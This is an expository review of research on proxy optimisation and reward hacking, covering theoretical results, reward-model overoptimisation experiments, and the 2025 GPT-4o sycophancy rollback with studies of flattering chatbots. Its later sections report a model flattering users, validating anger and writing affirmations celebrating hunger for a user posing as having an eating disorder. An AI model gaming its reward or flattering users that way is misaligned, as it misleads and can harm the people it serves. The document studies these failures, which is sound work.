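Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which people want more of, and give an AI system a proxy that covers only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up more of a shared resource, and no attribute can fall below its minimum. The system may change the world by any feasible route, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value.

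Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a stable state under this process, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum. This need not be bad for people, since the minimum may be acceptable or the attribute unimportant.

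Under the second theorem, it is bad when, for every level of utility u, the set of states that the resource constraint allows and that people value at u or more is *compact*. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u and every incomplete proxy, a low enough floor under an omitted attribute guarantees that utility ends up no higher than u. When it holds, no choice of which attributes to leave out is safe, and the possible loss is unlimited.

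Diminishing returns are the main way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. Without diminishing returns, the harm can vanish. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives a case in which welfare is x + 2y, resources limit x + y to 5, and the proxy counts only y. An extra unit of y always replaces one unit of x and is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises welfare.

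Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy counts revenue and engagement quality, utility rises, levels off and then falls, and their plots show an eventual loss for every other pair of attributes too. The size of the loss is easy to work out. The proxy is highest when its two attributes stand at 7.07 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1, whereas a balanced system would reach 20. Users therefore lose overall only if the recommender started above 14.1. (A sum of squares rises with an attribute only above zero, so driving diversity below zero would free no resources. The example shows a limited loss, not the unlimited one in the theorem.)

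### A guaranteed minimum

Neth objects that the second theorem shows only that optimisation *would* be ruinous if the floors were low enough. In the example with a and b, the outcome depends on the floor under b. With a floor of 0.1, welfare ends at −0.01. A floor of 1 stops the decline at 2.20, so people lose some of the gains but remain better off than at the start. With a floor of 3, b's starting level, welfare does not decline. A guaranteed minimum can therefore protect people, but only if someone can measure b well enough to enforce it, and things are often left out of a proxy because they are hard to measure.

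Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. We could compress welfare into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of outcomes. The optimiser would make the same choices, and people would regret them just as before, yet the theorem's condition would fail.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with the first theorem, this implies that full optimisation ends in net harm. The example meets the condition when the floor under b is below 0.64. Neth illustrates it with a university department that maximises its publication count. The department may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for having none that matter.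 Actual Balance is easier to check than compactness because it depends only on how people rank outcomes. Like the theorems, it describes where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm arrives.

### When the measured good needs the omitted one

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that cutting any attribute frees resources for the others. This rules out cases where the omitted attribute helps produce the measured one. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as complements if effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as substitutes if it raises that cost.

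Suppose, for example, that a is a factory's output, b is maintenance, and each unit of maintenance can support at most two units of output. Starting from a = 2 and b = 3, the optimiser can raise output to 6 before it has to add maintenance. It ends at a = 6.67 and b = 3.33, with welfare of 3.10. Maintenance, the omitted good, ends higher than it started, and welfare never falls. Maintenance is less protected when output depends on it less. If one unit of maintenance could support nine units of output, the optimiser would reduce b to 1, and welfare would end at 2.20, as before.

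Complementarity in what people *want* has the opposite effect. If a is useful only with b, so that welfare equals the smaller of the two, welfare stops rising at a = 3 and falls from 3 to 1 as the optimiser raises a from 7 to 9.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an AI agent that divides limited effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators check. They accept that unchecked dimensions can "free-ride" on effort spent on related checked ones, but argue that under-investment persists wherever the relation is imperfect. Their agent also cares somewhat about the true goal. In the example with a and b, an optimiser that weighted ln(a) and welfare equally would stop at a = 6.67 and b = 3.33. Such under-investment is a much weaker result than harm, since it means only that the outcome falls short of the best possible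 one.

Wang and Huang expect the gap to widen as agents acquire more tools, because evaluators would have to check how the tools work together as well as each tool separately. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If even a fixed fraction of pairs matters and evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality that evaluators check tends to zero. A single score for the whole result would work if it responded to every dimension in the right proportion, but such a score is hard to build. Wang and Huang reject the idea because one number supplies only one dimension of feedback, which is unconvincing because the true goal in their own model is also a single number.

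### Counting everything at the wrong rate

An objective can go wrong in the same way even if it leaves nothing out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently from how people would. The frontier is the set of states in which one attribute can't be increased without reducing another. If people value some point on the frontier at η or less, then optimising some proxy of this kind leads to a state they value at no more than η. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI agent has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but still sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

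In the example with a and b, a proxy of a + 0.9b counts the two goods almost equally, but the optimiser still drives b to its floor because moving a unit from b to a always adds 0.1 to the proxy. A proxy of 0.9 ln(a) + 0.1 ln(b) gives b far too little weight, but the optimiser stops at a = 9 and b = 1, where welfare is still above its starting level. Here, including diminishing returns in the proxy helps more than getting the weights nearly right.

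Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but acknowledge that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one. They also note that such a proxy at least leads to the frontier, so it wastes nothing.

### Two remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to limit the system's impact by making it hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. In the example, b stays at 3 and the optimiser stops at a = 7, where welfare is 3.04, close to the maximum of 3.22. This remedy is hard to apply because the system must avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has specified to it.

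The second remedy is to update the objective as the world changes. At regular intervals, a person inspects the current state and either supplies a new proxy or switches the system off. This fails if the system may take any action, because it could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which takes from omitted attributes only as much as it needs to raise the proxy. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the moment, a small enough efficient step always raises utility. The person must update the proxy before the system has moved too far, so the system has to change the world slowly enough for the person to react.

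The guarantee can end before the resources run out. In the example, a starts with the higher sensitivity, so the person chooses it as the proxy. At a = b = 3 the two sensitivities are equal and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement, although 4 units of resources are still unused.

Combining the remedies gives a stronger result, in which the process converges to the best feasible state if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex. In each round, the proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant while it moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. Neth points out that the person must be able to measure every attribute at some stage and must know how much each one contributes to true utility, and people use proxies because they lack that knowledge. Neth suggests a less demanding rule: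 stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. This rule requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but it does not guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement.

### Why progress on both ends at a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turn from gains to harms geometrically, without needing a list of attributes. An agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions, and each action earns a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. How often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight, defines a point in a space with many dimensions. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward, so a reward function acts as a direction in the space, and policies score higher the further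 they lie in that direction. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random.

The proxy and the true reward are two such directions. Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of the rewards that no choice of policy could affect, then use the angle between the two directions to measure how much they differ. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

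Training begins inside the solid, where the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move straight in its direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to bend and follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 60 degrees. At first, each unit of movement in the proxy's direction adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. The path then meets a wall whose perpendicular is 30 degrees from the proxy's direction, on the side where the true reward lies. Each unit of movement along the wall adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. If the perpendicular were 30 degrees to the other side of the proxy's direction, each unit would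 add 0.5 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward.

The true reward falls only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the wall's perpendicular. The slack example follows the same rule, with the limit a + b = 10 as a wall whose perpendicular is 45 degrees from the proxy's direction. At a = 7 and b = 3, welfare rises fastest in a direction 67 degrees from the proxy's, so it falls along the wall. At a = 2 and b = 8, that angle is 14 degrees, so welfare keeps rising.

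A path through a solid with many faces may bend repeatedly. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each stretch of the steepest path gains no more proxy reward per unit of movement than the one before. Later stretches therefore point further from the proxy's direction, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

They looked for such declines in 30,400 runs on small artificial problems, including grids, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees and randomly generated environments. They blended pairs of random reward functions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward fell from a peak in 19.3 per cent of runs. This figure depends on the mix of problems and proxies, and it counts any drop, however small, even if the reward stayed above its starting level. In further tests on random environments, drops tended to be larger when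 the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider, while the number of states made no significant difference.

### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also yields a rule for stopping in time. Let θ be an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training produces a series of policies, and it should stop at the first one from which the next step would satisfy

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × ‖R‖,

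where distance is measured in the space of frequencies and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, which is also the gain per unit of distance when the path heads straight in the proxy's direction. With θ at 60 degrees, training stops once the rate of gain drops below 87 per cent of that maximum. With θ at 20 degrees, it continues until the rate drops below 34 per cent. Below the threshold, the path has turned so far from the proxy that some reward within θ of it would fall. If the rate of gain never rises along the path, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on it.

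If the true angle is larger than the assumed bound θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. If the bound is larger than necessary, the rule remains safe but stops training too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward or from what is known about how the proxy was learned. The method also requires the frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

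Stopping early prevented a decline in every experiment, but lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in the random environments and largest in those with a cliff. The rule loses reward because it does not distinguish walls along which the true reward would rise from those along which it would fall. In the two-dimensional case with θ at 60 degrees, it stops at both walls, including the one along which the true reward would have risen twice as fast as before. In the four-fifths of runs without a decline, stopping early could at best match the true reward from continuing. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

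They also derive a training objective that is not limited to policies on a single path. It selects the policy with the highest worst-case reward over all rewards within θ of the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst-case reward, for proxies that are merely correlated with the true reward.

Another of their proposals resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy. Whenever the rule would halt training, the engineers consult a costly but better source, such as human feedback, for an improved proxy and a tighter bound on the angle, then resume training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of consultations, if the source can eventually bring the angle arbitrarily close to zero.

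## Language models optimised against a learned reward

Researchers now study overoptimisation mainly in reward models, the learned proxies used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can choose how much data to train a reward model on and how far to optimise against it, and measure how quality changes as optimisation continues.

### From comparisons to a score

In RLHF, engineers usually start by fine-tuning the language model on answers that people wrote, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes. Good written answers are expensive, so the rest of the training relies on people's choices between pairs of answers.

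A reward model is usually a language model with a changed output: it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, M. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M_A − M_B)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, while a response that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability of the choices people made. If people chose A although B scored one point higher, the formula gave that choice a probability of only 27 per cent, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every score would change nothing.

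The trained reward model can score answers that no person has seen. Best-of-n uses these scores to choose among the language model's answers, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update to the language model makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

Reward models are open to extremal failure because the human comparisons cover only the kinds of answers that people saw. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

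### The 2022 experiment

Measuring how quality changes over a wide range of optimisation pressure would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI instead replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score was by definition the goal G. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and the team trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

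As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and G measured from its starting level, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

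The formulas also show when optimisation does net harm by pushing the gold score below its starting level. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance but four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at a divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates, net harm begins at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million candidates. Few users would generate that many. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and net harm begins about 2.7 times further out. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run could reach net harm by training for about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak.

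The position of the peak depended mainly on the proxy and little on the size of the language model. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size while β shrank as proxies grew, so larger proxies peaked later. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a better level and gained less than the smaller one, but peaked at almost the same divergence. Training the proxy on more data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many new comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

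KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same improvement. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. A KL penalty, which gives no guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much like early stopping.

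These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can be erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
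| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Gao and colleagues think that α mostly reflects regressional failure, the ordinary effect of noise, and that β mostly reflects extremal failure, which occurs as answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. If so, collecting fresh comparisons during training should reduce extremal failure but not regressional failure. They also calculated the effect of dividing the same total distance into k rounds and training a new proxy for each. If α and β stayed constant and distances added up, the peak would be k times further out and k times higher. They expected this to hold only up to a limited number of rounds.

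The reinforcement-learning curve also appears with direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the curve's formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

### How much optimisation the data can support

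The 2022 experiment did not yield a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Write C for the number of comparisons and K for the KL budget, the largest divergence that the optimiser may use. In their model, the gain in the goal is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pC) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

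The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. To see how K limits the gain, suppose that the quality of ordinary answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Shifting the whole distribution upwards raises the average with the least KL divergence, and a shift of s produces a divergence of s²/(2σ²). If the divergence can be at most K, the average can therefore rise by at most σ√(2K), even if the optimiser has a perfect measure of the goal.

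The other limit is that the comparisons cover only some of the possible answers. C comparisons involve at most 2C different answers, of which about 2pC are relevant to the prompt. Qualities are independent in the model, so the data contain no information about any other answer. The optimiser can do no better than pick the best of those 2pC, and when qualities are normally distributed, the best of m answers is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

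The bound is nearly achievable. If people compare every pair among √(2C) answers, they obtain a complete ranking. Choosing the highest-ranked relevant answer that the budget allows then comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and p√C are large. Noisy comparisons follow the same law, though it may take more data to see it.

The data limit therefore rises very slowly with more data. With σ = 1 and p = 1, it is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37 per cent.

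To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold standard. It compared answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt, tried values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score.

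For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log C), where C is the number of comparisons in the dataset, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score across ten dataset sizes. A line in √C explained 80 per cent, and a line in C explained 57 per cent. Results were similar for the larger proxies, and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweighted the same answers instead of training a model. When noise changed a third of the labels, the line in √(log C) still explained about 95 or 96 per cent. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by 10,000 or so.

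The experiment is strong evidence of very slow growth but weaker evidence for the square root. A line in log C fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variance for the smallest proxy, and √(log C) fitted significantly better in statistical terms only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The number of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand, so the curve may reflect the value of more varied prompts as much as the value of more comparisons.

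The bound suggests stopping at a divergence K that grows in step with log(pC). Stopping earlier leaves possible gains unused, and continuing further cannot raise the ceiling. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − 1, so twice as many comparisons justify twice as many candidates. In reinforcement learning, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. Because nobody knows p for a real system, the rule gives only the increase in K as C grows, not the value of K to start from.

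The theory also explains a plateau in quality better than a decline. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. For such a proxy, expected quality always equals the expected proxy score, so optimising it harder can never make expected quality worse. The declines in experiments must therefore come from reward models that make imperfect use of their data, and the theory does not describe how those models go wrong. The experiment also did not test the stopping rule directly, because it tested the height of the peaks, not their position, and the team located each peak from the gold scores.

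### When the curve takes another shape

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse best-of-n by relating an answer's true quality to its rank under the proxy. The rank, u, runs from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. In their toy example, quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it peaks at about the 92nd percentile and is zero at the very top. If the best answer's quality is set to 1, expected quality is 0.19 with one candidate, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13, and is back at 0.19 with 156.

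Other relations between rank and quality give other curves. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four:

| Regime | Effect of drawing more candidates |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Quality keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Quality rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Quality falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Quality falls from the start |

Their central theorem, that the curve turns at most once whatever the proxy, is too strong. For example, if quality equals u − u³⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, best-of-n raises it to 0.70 at n = 6, lowers it to 0.29 at around n = 170, and then raises it towards 1. The curve turns at most as many times as quality does along the proxy's ranking, so the four regimes cover every proxy for which quality turns at most once.

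Going from one candidate answer to two changes expected quality by twice the covariance between quality and rank, so the second candidate helps exactly when quality and rank are positively correlated. This correlation doesn't guarantee that adding more candidates will keep helping. With very many candidates, only the top of the ranking matters, so quality eventually falls if the highest-ranked answers are worse than those just below them.

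Khalaf and colleagues report all of these patterns except steady improvement. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold reward model, then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Quality often rose and then fell, especially with noisy labels or little data. In some runs it fell from the start, and in others it stayed flat or fell before improving at large n.

*APLOT* (2025) compares several reward models in best-of-n, using a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With some of them, the gold score levelled off or declined beyond a KL divergence of 2 (about 19 candidates), but with the paper's own reward model it kept rising across the whole range tested. With that model, the score may peak beyond the tested range, but a user who stops within it has no overoptimisation to avoid.

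Some errors in the reward can even make training more effective. Reinforcement learning adjusts an answer's probability by an amount that depends on how common the answer already is and how far its reward exceeds the average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common, mediocre answer can therefore slow progress towards a rare, excellent one.

Suppose an excellent answer has reward 1 and probability 0.001, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.1, and all others have reward −1. The average reward is −0.82. In a simple model where answers share no features, the initial push on each answer is its probability times its advantage over the average. That is 0.0018 for the excellent answer and 0.16 for the mediocre one, 89 times as much. The mediocre answer soon dominates, the average approaches 0.8, and the excellent answer then has a small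 advantage and an even smaller probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay in learning the excellent answer can be arbitrarily long. A proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1 would remove this obstacle.

The proof covers a single prompt and a much simplified language model, but training on real models showed a similar effect. The team trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both. This did not happen every time, and in some cases giving half the reward for each worked better.

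A reward model's accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how useful it is in training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 different reward models and compared the gains with how often each reward model ranked answers correctly. Even after they adjusted this measure to ignore errors that should be harmless, its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The problem is specific to methods that train on the reward model's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

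### Evidence from human judges

The main weakness of this evidence is that the gold standard is nearly always another model. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored "a pothole" above "a sponge", though most people would surely disagree. On that prompt, choosing from 30,000 candidates therefore looks better than choosing from ten when judged by the gold score. Gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, particularly if they come from the same family, as they did in 2022. Optimisation that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so the harm would not show up in the experiment. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different families, but they too leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

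Hsu and colleagues also found the later decline in tasks with checkable answers, so it does not depend entirely on model judges. Results from such tasks are weaker evidence about advice or essays, whose quality is a matter of human judgement.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, do use human judgements as the goal. They took collections of texts, including summaries and translations, in which several people had rated each item. One person's ratings served as the proxy and the other people's as the goal, or GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. For a small KL divergence K, they show that the gain in human ratings is approximately

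A√K + BK.

A is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy and goal, and the goal's standard deviation. When the correlation is 1, the first term is σ√(2K), which equals the limit that a KL budget sets in the model of Aouad and colleagues. B describes whether the gain starts to level off or speeds up.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than they could with A alone. But they tested divergences only up to 0.10, about half that of best-of-2, and they reweighted existing texts instead of generating new ones. When they trained a language model, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same divergence, and they measured it with a reward model rather than human ratings. The study supports the early part of the curve with human ratings, but it did not test the stronger optimisation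 at which other experiments found a decline.

Human ratings are also only a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues warn that people can choose answers that merely appear to match their intentions, a further source of overoptimisation that their set-up could not capture. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

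## User approval and engagement as proxies for benefit

Companies that run chatbots and social networks collect far more human feedback than any research team could pay for. They record which replies users rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether users come back the next day, and which posts they linger on. These signals show whether someone liked a reply or paid attention to a post, but not whether it did them any good.

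### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, describes the training and testing in more detail.

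OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover things such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But clicks can also favour agreeable replies, and the company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

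Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of a primary score and a thumbs score. A candid reply has a primary score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.6, while a flattering reply has 0.5 and 0.9. The candid reply earns the higher reward as long as the thumbs score has less than half the weight. If that weight starts at 0.3 and two separate changes each add 0.15, either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.71 to 0.68. With both changes, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.74 to 0.68.

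Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published guide to model behaviour discourages it. Some expert testers who had tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the good results from the other tests and released the model anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

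The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which were similar to the signals that training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well on the test, just as a proxy reward model looks better than it is when the gold model shares its mistakes. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, warned more generally in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores more than for real help.

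The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. On Sunday, OpenAI responded to the problems by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

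OpenAI then changed how it approves releases, committing to block a launch over behavioural problems, including problems of personality, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In training, it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It planned to let users choose among several default personalities too, though this would not reduce flattery if users chose a flattering one.

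The episode covers only one step on the curve. Test users seemed to approve of the new version more than the previous one, but OpenAI judged that the model's behaviour had got worse, so some earlier gains were lost. OpenAI did not publish measurements of how much either version benefited users, or results with less weight on the thumbs signal. Its accounts therefore cannot show where any peak in benefit lay or whether users would have been better off without ChatGPT. They also cannot separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, several of which OpenAI thought may have contributed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

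### What flattering replies do to judgement

Researchers have since tested whether sycophantic replies leave people worse off. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. It used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

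They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the difference that a sycophantic reply made, on scales from 1 to 7.

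| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying its stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, acting to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also rated their likelihood of returning to the same source 13 per cent higher after a sycophantic reply. Participants in the second experiment trusted a reply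 less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply swayed them just as much.

The size of these effects depends on the comparison. In the live chat, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The difference between the groups may therefore owe as much to condemnation as to flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody outside the live chat had judged who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The imagined disputes had an outside verdict, which makes them better evidence that flattery worsened people's judgement, but the team deliberately picked posts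 on which GPT-4o disagreed with the forum.

### A comparison with no chatbot at all

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that decided without AI, and reached a much more favourable result. Each of its 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted for a few minutes with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products, while the other was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

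| | No chatbot | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between people leaning opposite ways (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, yet it moved people away from their first inclination and closer to those who had leaned the other way. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that it would push people further apart. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version improved it by only 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

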